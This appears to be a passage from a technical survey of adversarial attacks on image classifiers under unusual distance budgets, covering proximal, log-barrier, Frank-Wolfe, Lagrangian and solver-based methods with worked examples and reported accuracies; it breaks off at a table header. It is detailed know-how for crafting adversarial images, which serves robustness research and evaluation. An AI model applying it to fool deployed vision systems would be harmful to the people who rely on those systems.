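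Even adapting Auto-PGD to L1 required changing the step as well as the projection. In L1-APGD, each step initially changes a fifth of the pixel values. Every 4% of the iterations, the attack resets this number to two thirds of the number of values changed in its best perturbation so far. If the number has hardly fallen since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, it resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best point.

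Croce and Hein also added a version that starts with larger budgets. It runs 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, 30% in one of radius 2ε and the rest in the true ball, projecting the best point onto the smaller ball whenever the radius shrinks. The same schedule could apply to any ball with a reliable projection, because it changes only the budget and the starting point.

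## Distances that are not differentiable

A projected gradient attack takes its step direction from the gradient of the model's loss, so it can still step when the distance isn't differentiable. How the attack enforces the budget determines whether it can then return to the ball.

| Part of the attack | What it needs from the distance |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient step on the loss | Nothing |
| Bisection toward the original | Values |
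| Newton projection, or a penalty on distance | Values and gradients |
| Exact projection, or a proximal step | A procedure that solves a small optimisation problem |

### Four kinds of trouble

Some distances have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. L1 has a kink wherever a pixel's change is zero. L-infinity has one wherever two pixels tie for the largest change, and any other maximum, such as the largest average change in any region of an image, also has kinks at ties. At a kink, an attack can use a subgradient, the slope of a flat surface that touches the function there without rising above it. But *A Principled Approach for Generating Adversarial Images under Non-Smooth Dissimilarity Metrics* (Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues, 2019) points out that a subgradient of L-infinity carries very little information because it involves only the pixel with the largest change. If the changes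 are (0.10, 0.09, 0.09), a small step reduces only the first, and then another pixel has the largest change. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem in their general-purpose solver by replacing the L-infinity limit with a separate limit on each pixel value.

Other distances have no gradient at the attack's starting point. The gradient of the Euclidean length is δ/‖δ‖₂, which is 0/0 when the perturbation δ is zero. LPIPS without the square has the same problem, and software may return "not a number", which spreads to every pixel. Starting from small random noise avoids this. Squaring the distance also avoids it, but the gradient at the start is then zero and gives no direction. An attack that computes the distance gradient only when the perturbation is over budget avoids the problem too, because the original image is always within budget.

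Counts, rounded values and compressed file sizes have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because they stay constant between jumps. A Newton projection would divide by zero, and a penalty would have no effect. Bisection also fails for counts. Halving a perturbation that changes five pixels leaves five pixels changed, so with a budget of three, every trial exceeds the limit and the search ends at the original image. Bisection works better for file sizes, which usually fall in steps as the perturbation shrinks.

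Finally, a distance may be available only as a program to query, such as a compiled image-quality tool. The function inside may be smooth, but the attacker sees only its output. Bisection still works, with about ten queries per projection. The attacker can also run an ordinary attack and choose among its images afterwards. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, did this with SSIM, the structural similarity index. They ran an L-infinity PGD attack for 20 steps and kept the misclassified image with the highest SSIM instead of the last image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate by about 6% to 11% when images needed an SSIM of at least 0.8.

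### Proximal operators

A proximal step handles kinks and counts without differentiating the distance. It applies the proximal operator from the multiplier recipe, but without searching for the weight that meets a budget. For a perturbation v, a distance h and a weight μ, the operator is

prox(v) = the u that minimises μ·h(u) + ½‖u − v‖₂².

The proximal gradient method uses it to minimise the sum of a smooth function s and a non-smooth function h. Each iteration takes a gradient step on s alone, then applies the operator:

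δ ← prox(δ − τ∇s(δ)), with μ equal to the step size τ.

If h is zero inside the ball and infinite outside it, the operator is the exact projection, so PGD is a special case of this method.

For L1, the problem separates by pixel. Take v = 0.5 and μ = 0.1. For positive u, the derivative of 0.1u + ½(u − 0.5)² is u − 0.4, so the best value is 0.4. If v is only 0.05, the derivative is u + 0.05, which is positive for every positive u, so the best value is 0. The general rule is soft-thresholding:

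u = sign(v)·max(|v| − μ, 0).

For L0, keeping a change v to a pixel adds μ to the objective, however large the change, while resetting the pixel adds ½v². The proximal operator therefore keeps the change as it is if |v| exceeds √(2μ) and otherwise sets it to zero, which is hard-thresholding. For L2, it shortens the whole perturbation by μ. For L-infinity, it subtracts from the perturbation its projection onto an L1 ball of radius μ, which reduces the largest changes to a common magnitude.

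| Distance | Result for v = (0.5, −0.2, 0.05) and μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| L1 | (0.4, −0.1, 0) |
| L2 | (0.41, −0.16, 0.04) |
| L-infinity | (0.4, −0.2, 0.05) |
| L0 | (0.5, 0, 0) |

With μ = 0.5, the L-infinity operator gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.05). It lowers two pixels in one step, which a subgradient step would not do.

According to *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021), the proximal method also converges faster on convex problems. Its error after T iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for subgradient steps. Attacking a neural network is not a convex problem, so these rates are not guaranteed there. Pooladian and colleagues cite a weaker guarantee that allows s to be non-convex. With a suitable step size, the objective never rises, and the method can converge only to a stationary point. This guarantee still requires h to be convex, so it doesn't cover L0.

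### The log-barrier attack

Pooladian and colleagues built their attack for the minimum-distance problem. It starts with an image so noisy that the model misclassifies it and moves that image toward the original. The objective is

h(δ) − λ·log(margin),

where the margin is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The second term is a barrier. It grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, which keeps the image on the misclassified side of the decision boundary.

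Suppose the margin along some line is t − 1 at distance t from the original, so the boundary lies at t = 1. The objective t − λ·log(t − 1) is then lowest at t = 1 + λ. With λ = 0.1, the attack stops 0.1 beyond the boundary, and reducing λ brings it closer.

Each iteration has five parts:

1. Take a gradient step on the barrier term.
2. Apply the proximal operator of the distance.
3. Clip the image to the pixel range.
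4. If the model now classifies the image correctly, move back toward the previous image until it doesn't.
5. Measure the distance and save the image if it is the closest so far.

The measurement in the last part matters because moving back mixes two images. The mixture can change every pixel that either image changes, including pixels that hard-thresholding had just reset.

The standard settings were 900 iterations, with λ reduced every 30 iterations. The table gives the median size of the perturbations found in 2019 on ordinarily trained networks, and then the smallest median among the competing attacks.

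| Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 6, against 11 | 39, against 80 | 268, against 1,175 |
| L2 | 1.35, against 1.35 | 0.115, against 0.132 | 0.524, against 0.568 |
| L-infinity | 0.167, against 0.176 | 0.0029, against 0.0059 | 0.0666, against 0.0025 |

The attack did best on L0. Under that distance, it needed only 13 changes on a CIFAR-10 network trained with L-infinity adversarial training, fewer than on the ordinary network. But nearly all the competing attacks ran with their default settings, which may have made the new attack look better by comparison. Hard-thresholding was too strict on ImageNet, so the L0 result there comes from soft-thresholding.

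On ImageNet under the L-infinity distance, the log-barrier attack did far worse than ordinary PGD, producing an error rate of 33.8% against PGD's 98.6% within a budget of 8/255. Pooladian and colleagues suspect that the decision boundaries are too irregular for a method that follows them closely. The proximal operator was exact in this test, so handling the distance exactly doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

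They also tried total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels. Its operator has no simple formula, but existing software computes it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, many of the resulting images had a faint colour tint. A change that brightens every pixel equally has a total variation of zero, so even a ball of radius zero contains strong uniform tints, limited only by the pixel range.

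### The primal-dual proximal attack

The attack by Matyasko and Chau doesn't need a misclassified starting image. It minimises

μ·h(δ) + log(1 + exp(−margin)),

and adjusts the weight μ during the run. While the model's answer is still correct, μ falls and the attack concentrates on causing an error. Once the model is wrong, μ rises and the proximal step shrinks the perturbation. The attack is called primal-dual because it updates the perturbation and the multiplier together. Earlier attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, ran a full optimisation for each trial value of the multiplier.

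The attack adjusts μ based on whether the model misclassifies the image, a test that has no useful gradient, so it updates δ using the smooth logarithmic loss instead. Because this loss can fall without causing an error, the attack saves an image only after checking its predicted label and its true norm.

Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD. A single run measures accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget.

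In 2021, Matyasko and Chau tested three networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine. They averaged adversarial accuracy over five budgets per network. Their attack gave the lowest average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and norm. The exception was L-infinity on Restricted ImageNet, where PGD averaged 27.4% and their attack 27.5%. Their attack's advantage was largest for L0 on the same dataset, where it averaged 28.8% and the next best attack 46.3%. They tuned the settings of every attack, which makes this a fairer test than the one in 2019, but they left out the log-barrier attack.

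### Keeping the k largest changes

A budget of at most k changed pixels isn't convex, but its exact projection is easy to compute. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, derived the exact projection onto the budget and the pixel range together. It clips every pixel to its allowed range, then computes how much keeping each clipped value instead of the original reduces the squared distance to the point being projected. It keeps the k pixels with the largest reductions and resets the rest to their original values.

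For example, let the original be (0.95, 0.50, 0.50) and the point after a step (1.55, 0.80, 0.40), with k = 1. The first pixel has the largest proposed change, 0.6, but can brighten by only 0.05, so its gain is 0.6² − 0.55² = 0.0575. The second pixel can make its full change, so its gain is 0.3² = 0.09. The projection keeps the second pixel's change and gives (0.95, 0.80, 0.50). Ranking the changes before clipping would have selected the first pixel instead, despite its smaller gain.

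The projection can stop the attack from making progress, even though it introduces no error. Suppose k = 1 and one pixel has already changed by 0.5. If each step changes a more useful pixel by 0.1, the projection resets that pixel every time, so its changes never accumulate. In 2019, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, PGD₀, succeeded on 39.3% of Restricted ImageNet images when allowed to change up to 100 pixels, while CornerSearch, their slower search without gradients, succeeded on 64.0%.

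### Straight-through gradients

Computing a straight-through gradient means running a non-differentiable operation normally in the forward pass and using a simpler function's derivative in the backward pass. For rounding, that derivative is usually 1, as if rounding left its input unchanged.

With the substitute gradient, an attack can appear to make progress when it hasn't. If an attack brightens ten pixels by 0.4 grey levels each, this counts as a total change of 4 levels under the straight-through gradient, but saving the image in whole levels removes the entire change. The attacker therefore has to save the final image, reload it, and check both its distance and its label.

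*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) applies this idea to count budgets. It represents the perturbation as a magnitude for each colour value, multiplied by a mask that is 1 for k pixels and 0 for the others. The attack gives each pixel a score, maps the scores to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, and selects the k highest. The backward pass skips the selection and uses the derivative of the sigmoid. A pixel's score can therefore build up over many steps before the pixel enters the mask, which PGD₀ doesn't allow.

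The forward pass always uses a true mask, so the pixel count is correct. The error is in the direction of the updates, because small changes in the scores usually don't change the top k. Zhong and Liu draw new random scores whenever the mask stays the same for three iterations. They also run a second version whose backward pass uses the sigmoid values instead of the mask, so magnitudes outside the mask also keep changing.

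The table gives accuracy in per cent for two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 20 pixels.

| Attack | Trained with PGD₀ | Trained with Sparse-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 84.5 |
| PGD₀ | 56.0 | 78.0 |
| Sparse-PGD, gradient through the mask | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| Sparse-PGD, gradient for all pixels | 21.6 | 75.3 |
| Sparse-RS, a random search | 2.9 | 36.2 |
| Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS combined | 2.4 | 36.2 |

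The first network seemed to withstand PGD₀ but had almost no robustness to the combined attack. The second is clearly better, but it is still about twice as accurate under Sparse-PGD as under a random search that uses no gradients. An evaluation should therefore include at least one attack that doesn't depend on the substitute derivative.

### Smooth surrogates

A surrogate replaces the distance itself with a differentiable approximation. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, approximate the L0 count by

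Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.1 as 0.909, both close to the correct value of 1. But a change of 0.001 counts as only 0.001. An attack could alter all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much and score 3.1, about the same as for three large changes. A smaller σ makes the count more accurate but flattens the function for large changes, so its gradient does almost nothing to reduce them.

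Cinà and colleagues found that, with the surrogate alone, the attack altered every input value slightly. They therefore undo all changes below a threshold at every iteration. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the model misclassifies the image and falls otherwise. The attack then ranks its successful images by the true count of changed values.

With a budget of 24 colour values on one robust CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of images, compared with 72.5% for Sparse-RS, 66.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD and 38.2% for PGD₀. When the attacks instead sought the smallest perturbation, σ-zero changed a median of 11 values on the same network, compared with 63 for the primal-dual proximal attack. Cinà and colleagues argue that the primal-dual attack's relaxations of L0 don't set the smallest changes exactly to zero. But the operators that Matyasko and Chau describe do set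 them to zero, and the comparison used default settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap.

Attacks that enforce a distance budget through a penalty need a final check that each image is within the budget, even when the distance is differentiable. Liang and colleagues ran the fast version of the Lagrangian perceptual attack, which has no final projection, and found that 41.6% of its images exceeded the LPIPS budget with a margin loss and 73.8% with cross-entropy. Counting those images as successes would have made the attack look far stronger than it was.

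### Finite differences

If only distance values are available, an attacker can estimate the slope for each pixel value by changing it slightly:

slopeᵢ ≈ (d(x, x′ + h·eᵢ) − d(x, x′)) / h,

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. Zhong and Liu list several attacks that estimate the gradient of the loss this way when the model can't supply it. For a 224 × 224 colour image, one full gradient takes 150,529 evaluations. Averaging over random directions reduces the number but makes the estimate noisier. Bisection needs only about ten, so finite differences are worth considering only when moving straight toward the original removes too much of the perturbation.

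A small h amplifies rounding error. If a tool reports its score to three decimal places, rounding can shift the estimated slope by up to 0.001/h, which is 0.1 for h = 0.01. A larger h reduces this error but averages the slope over more of the curve, which may include a kink. The method is useless for counts of changed pixels, because the estimate is zero for a pixel that has already changed and 1/h for one that hasn't. A Newton step based on estimated slopes can also stop outside the ball, so the last query should measure the finished image.

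### SSIM

SSIM is smooth in its usual form but still awkward to use as a budget. For one patch, it is the product of two factors:

S₁ = (2mm′ + C₁) / (m² + m′² + C₁),

S₂ = (2c + C₂) / (v + v′ + C₂).

Here m and m′ are the mean brightness of the original and altered patches, v and v′ are their variances, and c is their covariance. For pixels between 0 and 1, C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009. Identical patches score 1.

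The gradient of 1 − SSIM is zero at the original image because SSIM is at its maximum there. The square root of 1 − SSIM has an undefined gradient there. An alternative form of SSIM uses standard deviations, which have no gradient in a perfectly flat patch.

SSIM is also extremely sensitive in flat areas. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, unrelated to the picture, lowers S₂ to 0.0009/0.0018 = 0.5 in a patch of uniform grey, but only to 0.989 in a textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.2. A Newton correction or a penalty therefore acts mostly on flat areas.

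SSIM isn't concave, so the set of images above a given score need not be convex. Hameed and György therefore set a separate minimum for each factor. For a single patch, this gives a surprisingly simple shape. Let a and b be the original and altered patches after subtracting their means, and let C be C₂ times the number of pixels. Rearranging S₂ ≥ ζ, for a positive ζ, gives

‖b − a/ζ‖₂² ≤ ‖a‖₂²·(1/ζ² − 1) + C·(1/ζ − 1).

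This is a Euclidean ball centred on a higher-contrast copy of the original pattern. The limit on S₁ confines the mean brightness to an interval. The mean and the pattern are perpendicular components of the patch, so projecting each separately gives the exact projection onto the set that satisfies both limits, before any clipping to the pixel range. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) uses the same split to pose an attack as a convex problem with quadratic constraints.

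Splitting the SSIM index into two factors changes the threat model. Requiring each factor to be at least 0.99 guarantees a product of at least 0.980, but it excludes an image with factors of 1 and 0.985, whose product is higher. The feasible set is also no longer a simple ball when SSIM averages many overlapping patches. For colour images, Hameed and György average the three channels, as does *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. An image whose channels score 0.7, 1 and 1 then meets a minimum average of 0.9 despite the damage to one channel.

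Hameed and György enforced their limits with multipliers instead of a projection. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, their attack succeeded on almost every image, and on more than 80% with an SSIM of at least 0.8. L-infinity PGD succeeded on 7%, but it was limited to a budget of 0.3, which didn't apply to the SSIM attack. On CIFAR-10 they set both minimums to 0.99, yet 0.65% of the successful images against one defence had an SSIM below 0.7, which can only be detected by measuring the finished images.

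### CIEDE2000

CIEDE2000 uses the lightness, chroma (colourfulness) and hue (angle on the colour wheel) of two colours to estimate how different they look. It has several of the problems above. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* includes it among its distances.

The colour-distance formula ends in a square root, so it has no gradient for a pixel that hasn't changed. Starting from noise helps only until clipping returns a pixel to its original value. Chroma is also a square root that reaches zero for greys, and greys have no hue angle, so gradients can be undefined at every pixel of a black-and-white photograph. Adding a tiny constant inside each root and setting the hue of greys to an arbitrary value keeps the gradients finite but introduces a small error in the distance.

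The formula is also discontinuous where the two hues are opposite. It weights the hue difference according to the average of the two hues, taken along the shorter way round the hue wheel. As the hues pass through opposite positions, the shorter way switches sides and the average jumps by 180 degrees. For example, if two colours have equal lightness and a chroma of 10, and one hue is fixed at 10 degrees, the colour difference approaches 18.05 as the other hue approaches 190 degrees from below and 18.71 as it approaches from above.

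The jump is much smaller for colours near grey. With a chroma of 1, the two values are 1.979 and 1.986. Opposite hues can be close in colour only if both are nearly grey, so an attack with a small budget per pixel encounters only these small jumps. They can still push an image over a strict limit, and they don't show up in the gradient. Bisection stays within the limit if it returns the lower end of its interval. A Newton projection can step across a jump, so the attack should recompute the distance with the original formula, without the added constants, and fall back on bisection if the image is over budget.

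## Attacks that avoid the projection

The Frank-Wolfe method stays within budget without projecting by making each new image a weighted average of points already inside the ball, so it needs the ball to be convex. For non-convex balls such as those of LPIPS, an attack can instead add a penalty to its loss for exceeding the budget, or pass the constrained problem to a general-purpose solver.

### Frank-Wolfe

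The Frank-Wolfe method, also called conditional gradient, replaces the projection with a linear minimization oracle. Given the gradient g of the loss, this routine finds the point of the ball where a linear approximation of the loss is highest:

s = the z in the ball that maximises g·z.

(The name comes from minimising the negative of the loss.) The attack then moves part of the way from the current image to s:

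x′ ← (1 − τ)x′ + τs, with τ between 0 and 1.

Both points lie in the ball, so if the ball is convex, every point between them does too. With an LPIPS ball, some of those points can lie outside it, as in the banana example.

For a norm ball, the oracle takes the steepest step of size ε from the original input. In the ellipse x₁²/4 + x₂² ≤ 1 with the loss x₁ + x₂, its first call returns the maximum, (1.79, 0.45), which the radial attack never reached. A neural network's loss is curved, so the attack must call the oracle again after each move.

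The step fraction τ often follows a fixed schedule. Wu and colleagues use 2/(t + 1) at iteration t, so the first step goes all the way to s and the tenth covers 18% of the distance.

### The nuclear-norm oracle

For a nuclear-norm ball, the oracle needs only the gradient's largest singular value and the corresponding singular vectors, u and v. It returns the change ε·uvᵀ, which raises the linear approximation by ε times that singular value, the most that any change in the ball can.

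Suppose a two-by-two patch has a gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the budget for the sum of the change's singular values is 0.2. The gradient's largest singular value is 3, and the corresponding left and right singular vectors are both (0.71, 0.71), so the oracle brightens every pixel by 0.1. If the next gradient has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the oracle returns a change with rows (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1). Averaging the two changes gives rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Both singular values of this average are 0.1, so their sum equals the budget.

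Each call contributes a matrix of rank one, so an attack that starts from the original image produces a change of rank at most t after t iterations. Kazemi and colleagues suggest using the Lanczos algorithm to find the leading pair.

These attacks enforce the pixel range only at the end, by clipping the final image, because an oracle that handles both the ball and the pixel range is much harder to build. As with the spectral norm, clipping can push the perturbation over the budget. If one pixel of the uniformly brightened patch was already white, clipping resets its change to zero, and the nuclear norm of the perturbation rises from 0.2 to 0.224.

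For a norm that sums the nuclear norms of separate blocks, the best step changes a single block. The published formula selects the block whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm, but the correct choice is the block whose gradient has the largest singular value. If one block's gradient has singular values 3 and 0 and another's has 2 and 2, the formula selects the second block, and the resulting step is still feasible but gains 2ε instead of 3ε.

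### Results of the trace-norm attack

In 2020, Kazemi and colleagues ran 20 iterations of the attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity attacks. At a nuclear radius of 1, where they could see no difference between the altered images and the originals, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 44.3%. L-infinity PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 50.0%, although its perturbations had a greater average Euclidean length (1.68 against 1.38).

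The reported sizes suggest that the radius applied to each colour channel separately. At radius 1, the average nuclear norm was 0.91 but the Euclidean length was 1.38, and a matrix's Euclidean length can't exceed its nuclear norm. Three channels that each have a nuclear norm of at most 1 can have a combined Euclidean length of up to √3, or about 1.73, which would account for the 1.38.

A separate budget for each channel would also explain an odd result from 2021, when Kazemi and colleagues attacked networks with certificates against L2 changes. For a ResNet-18, the certificates covered 52.3% of images at an L2 radius of 0.25, but the attack reduced accuracy to 48.7% at a nuclear radius of 0.25. If that nuclear radius applied to the whole image, every allowed change would fall within the certified L2 radius, and accuracy could not drop below 52.3%. With a separate budget for each channel,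 the L2 length of a change can reach 0.43, which is outside the certified radius.

The 2020 experiments also included a PGD attack on the nuclear-norm ball. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two adversarially trained networks after 20 iterations.

| Nuclear radius | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Frank-Wolfe | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, PGD | MNIST LeNet, Frank-Wolfe | MNIST LeNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
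| 1 | 44.3 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 92.8 | 87.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 58.6 | 90.4 | 69.5 |

Frank-Wolfe was far stronger on CIFAR-10, but PGD was stronger on MNIST at the larger radii. Both attacks search the same ball, so in each case at least the weaker one must have searched it poorly. On CIFAR-10, tripling the radius lowered accuracy under PGD by only four percentage points, possibly because the steps were too short to make use of the larger ball. Kazemi and colleagues don't give the step size, so we can't conclude from these results that Frank-Wolfe is the better method.

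The starting point also affected Frank-Wolfe's results. With a random start, it reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy at radius 1 to 34.6% instead of 44.3%. On the MNIST network at radius 3, it reduced accuracy to 85.4%, slightly below the 87.5% under PGD.

In a 2021 ImageNet experiment, 100 iterations of Frank-Wolfe at radius 1 reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 50.0% to 38.3%. L-infinity PGD with a budget of 2/255 reduced it to 42.1%, and its perturbations were about twice as long in Euclidean distance. The length comparison favours Frank-Wolfe because an L-infinity attack is not designed to keep Euclidean length small. L2 PGD would have been a fairer baseline.

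### Frank-Wolfe on transport plans

For the Wasserstein ball, the oracle maximises Σ gⱼΠᵢⱼ over transport plans Π with the correct row totals and a transport cost of at most b. Adding a multiplier λ for the transport cost allows each row to be solved separately. Each pixel i then sends all its brightness to the destination j that maximises gⱼ − λCᵢⱼ.

Wu and colleagues found that this gives the right λ but not a usable plan. Suppose one pixel holds one unit of brightness, and the budget is 0.2. Moving the whole unit to a neighbouring pixel raises the linear approximation by 1 and uses 1 unit of budget, so the best plan moves 0.2 of the brightness. With any λ below 1, the computed plan moves all of it, which uses five times the budget. With any λ above 1, it moves none. At λ = 1, moving the brightness and leaving it in place are equally good, so λ doesn't determine how much to move. A tiny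 rounding error can therefore produce an image far outside the ball.

Their remedy is to add an entropy term with a small weight γ, which spreads each pixel's brightness over its possible destinations:

Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ · exp((gⱼ − λCᵢⱼ)/γ) / Σₖ exp((gₖ − λCᵢₖ)/γ).

With γ = 0.001, the pixel in the example sends 20% of its brightness at λ ≈ 1.0014. The share now changes continuously with λ, so bisection can find the plan that meets the budget. The share still changes very abruptly, and Newton's method sometimes failed to converge.

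The entropy term does less harm here than in projected Sinkhorn, because it is weighed against a gradient scaled so that its largest entry is 1, rather than against a tiny squared distance.

At a radius of 0.005 on CIFAR-10, Frank-Wolfe reduced accuracy to 3.7%, compared with 3.4% for PGD with dual projection, the exact projection onto transport plans. At a radius of 0.001, the figures were 33.5% and 30.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the smoothing and from their use of a fixed schedule for τ, whereas they had tuned PGD's step size.

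Both methods needed about 15 trial values of λ per iteration, but each trial was two to three times faster for Frank-Wolfe because it doesn't sort. The researchers therefore chose Frank-Wolfe for adversarial training, accepting a slightly weaker attack in exchange for the speed. On MNIST, the resulting network kept 59.7% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 under all three of their attacks, whereas a network trained with projected Sinkhorn kept 0.6%. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.005, the figures were 56.8% and 41.2%.

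### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

A penalty method lets the image leave the ball but makes it costly to stay outside. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack by Laidlaw and colleagues maximises

margin(x′) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where the margin is positive when the model is wrong, and d is LPIPS. Inside the ball the penalty is zero, so the attack follows the gradient of the margin alone.

A large enough λ keeps the maximum inside the ball. Suppose the margin and the distance both equal t along some line, and the budget is 1. Beyond the budget, the objective changes at a rate of 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, it keeps rising as the image moves further over budget. Any λ above 1 puts the maximum at t = 1. A squared penalty, λ(t − 1)², would put the maximum at 1 + 1/(2λ), which is over budget for every λ.

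The right λ differs between images, so the attack searches for it. It starts with λ = 0.01 and runs a full round of gradient steps. If the image ends over budget, the attack multiplies λ by ten and runs another round from there, for five rounds in total. It doesn't project at every step, but at the end it projects any image still outside the ball to guarantee a feasible result.

With AlexNet measuring the distance, each gradient step takes three forward and two backward passes. One step in each of five rounds therefore takes 15 forward and 10 backward passes, compared with 20 forward and 7 backward for one iteration of Perceptual PGD with bisection. The two attacks need a similar amount of computation when each round has as many steps as Perceptual PGD has iterations.

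The Lagrangian attack is much stronger, though. On a CIFAR-10 network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained with perceptual attacks, it reduced accuracy to 9.8%, compared with 26.6% for Perceptual PGD, possibly because the low early values of λ let it first find a misclassified image outside the ball and then bring it back. Croce and Hein's L1 attack deliberately does something similar by starting with a larger budget.

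Changing the distance requires no change to the method. *R-LPIPS* (2023) introduces a version of LPIPS trained to withstand adversarial changes and substitutes it for LPIPS in both perceptual attacks.

### Augmented Lagrangian attacks

Searching for λ in separate rounds wastes computation. An augmented Lagrangian method instead updates the multiplier during a single run. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* describes such an attack, called ALMA, for finding the smallest change that causes an error. ALMA minimises the distance and penalises correct classification.

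To measure how far the model is from an error, ALMA uses

y = (correct score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Let y be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, divided by the spread of the scores. It is negative exactly when the model is wrong. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change y. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two classes score 3 and 1, then y = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

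The penalty has a multiplier μ and a second parameter ρ:

P(y) = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 for y ≥ 0, and μy/(1 − ρy) for y < 0.

After each step, the slope of P at the current y becomes the proposed new multiplier. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.125 at y = 0.5 and 0.444 at y = −0.5. The multiplier therefore rises while the model is right, which gives more weight to causing an error, and falls once the model is wrong, which gives more weight to reducing the distance.

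Updating μ at every step makes it fluctuate, so ALMA averages the old and proposed values. In runs of 1,000 iterations, the old value has a weight of 0.9, so if μ is 1 and the proposed value is 2.125, μ rises only to 1.11. On one MNIST image, this averaging reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also multiplies ρ by 1.2 if ten iterations pass with little progress and it has not yet found an error.

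Unlike the proximal attacks, ALMA uses the gradient of the distance, so the distance must be differentiable almost everywhere. The table gives the median distance of ALMA's adversarial examples (lower is better), averaged over three networks per dataset.

| Attack | CIEDE2000, CIFAR-10 | CIEDE2000, ImageNet | LPIPS, CIFAR-10 | LPIPS, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.0247 | 0.0159 |
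| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.0060 | 0.0113 |
| Penalty with a search for its weight | 0.93 | 1.39 | 0.0047 | 0.0207 |
| Earlier attack designed for the distance | 2.72 | 3.42 | 0.0539 | 0.0579 |

The earlier attacks are PerC-AL for CIEDE2000 and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack for LPIPS. The Lagrangian attack, combined with a search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds, beat ALMA for LPIPS on CIFAR-10 but needed more than six times as many passes through the model.

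PerC-AL's result is partly due to errors in its code for the CIEDE2000 formula, which made the distances and gradients wrong. The ALMA team found the errors by inspecting the code and confirmed them with the test values published with the formula. Checking against published test values is also worth doing for other complicated distances.

The 100-iteration version is less reliable than its averages suggest. For LPIPS, it needed larger changes than the Lagrangian attack on both adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Its median change was 0.068 on one network and 0.077 on the other, compared with 0.051 and 0.064 for the Lagrangian attack.

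On CIFAR-10, 1,000 iterations of the attack gave a median SSIM of 0.99999 on an ordinary network and 0.9997 and 0.9998 on two adversarially trained ones. The tests included no other SSIM attack, so it isn't clear how close these changes are to the smallest possible.

### A general-purpose solver

Liang and colleagues adapted PyGRANSO, a solver for constrained problems whose functions may have kinks, so that they would not have to design a separate attack for each distance. PyGRANSO uses sequential quadratic programming. At each iteration, it approximates the constraints with linear functions and estimates curvature from how the gradients changed over earlier steps. It solves this simpler problem to get a direction, then searches along it for a step that makes enough progress.

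An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, and limiting each to between 0 and 1 gives 301,056 constraints, which makes every iteration slow. Constraint folding combines them into one. If each constraint has the form cᵢ(x′) ≤ 0, the folded version is

√(Σ max(cᵢ(x′), 0)²) ≤ 0.

Two pixels that are out of range by 0.03 and 0.04 give a folded value of 0.05. The folded value is zero only when every constraint holds, so the feasible set is unchanged. Folding introduces a kink at the boundary of that set, but PyGRANSO can handle it.

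The usual losses have no upper limit, so the solver may keep raising the loss instead of bringing the image within budget. To prevent this, the 2022 version clips the loss by capping the margin at 0.01, since any positive margin already means the model misclassifies the image. Once the loss reaches the cap, its gradient is zero, and the solver works only on satisfying the constraints.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to the minimum-distance problem and described its stopping rule. The solver stops when the constraint violation and an estimate of how far the point is from a local optimum both fall below a tolerance, usually 0.01. An attack that runs for a fixed number of iterations doesn't show whether either condition has been met. But a tolerance of 0.01 is 2% of an LPIPS budget of 0.5, so a strict evaluation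 should still measure the final image's distance and bring it within the budget if necessary.

They also tested the solver against its own results. On 60 CIFAR-10 images, they found the smallest L1.5 change that caused an error, then attacked each image with a budget 1.2 times that size. Each budget was large enough to include a known error, so accuracy should have been zero, but it was 13% because the solver missed some errors. In the same test with the L8 norm, accuracy was 1%.

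### The comparison under LPIPS

The table shows the 2022 results of Liang and colleagues for both losses on a perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network, with an LPIPS budget of 0.5. An attack counted as successful only if the image was misclassified and within budget.

| Attack | Success, margin loss | Over budget, margin loss | Success, cross-entropy | Over budget, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
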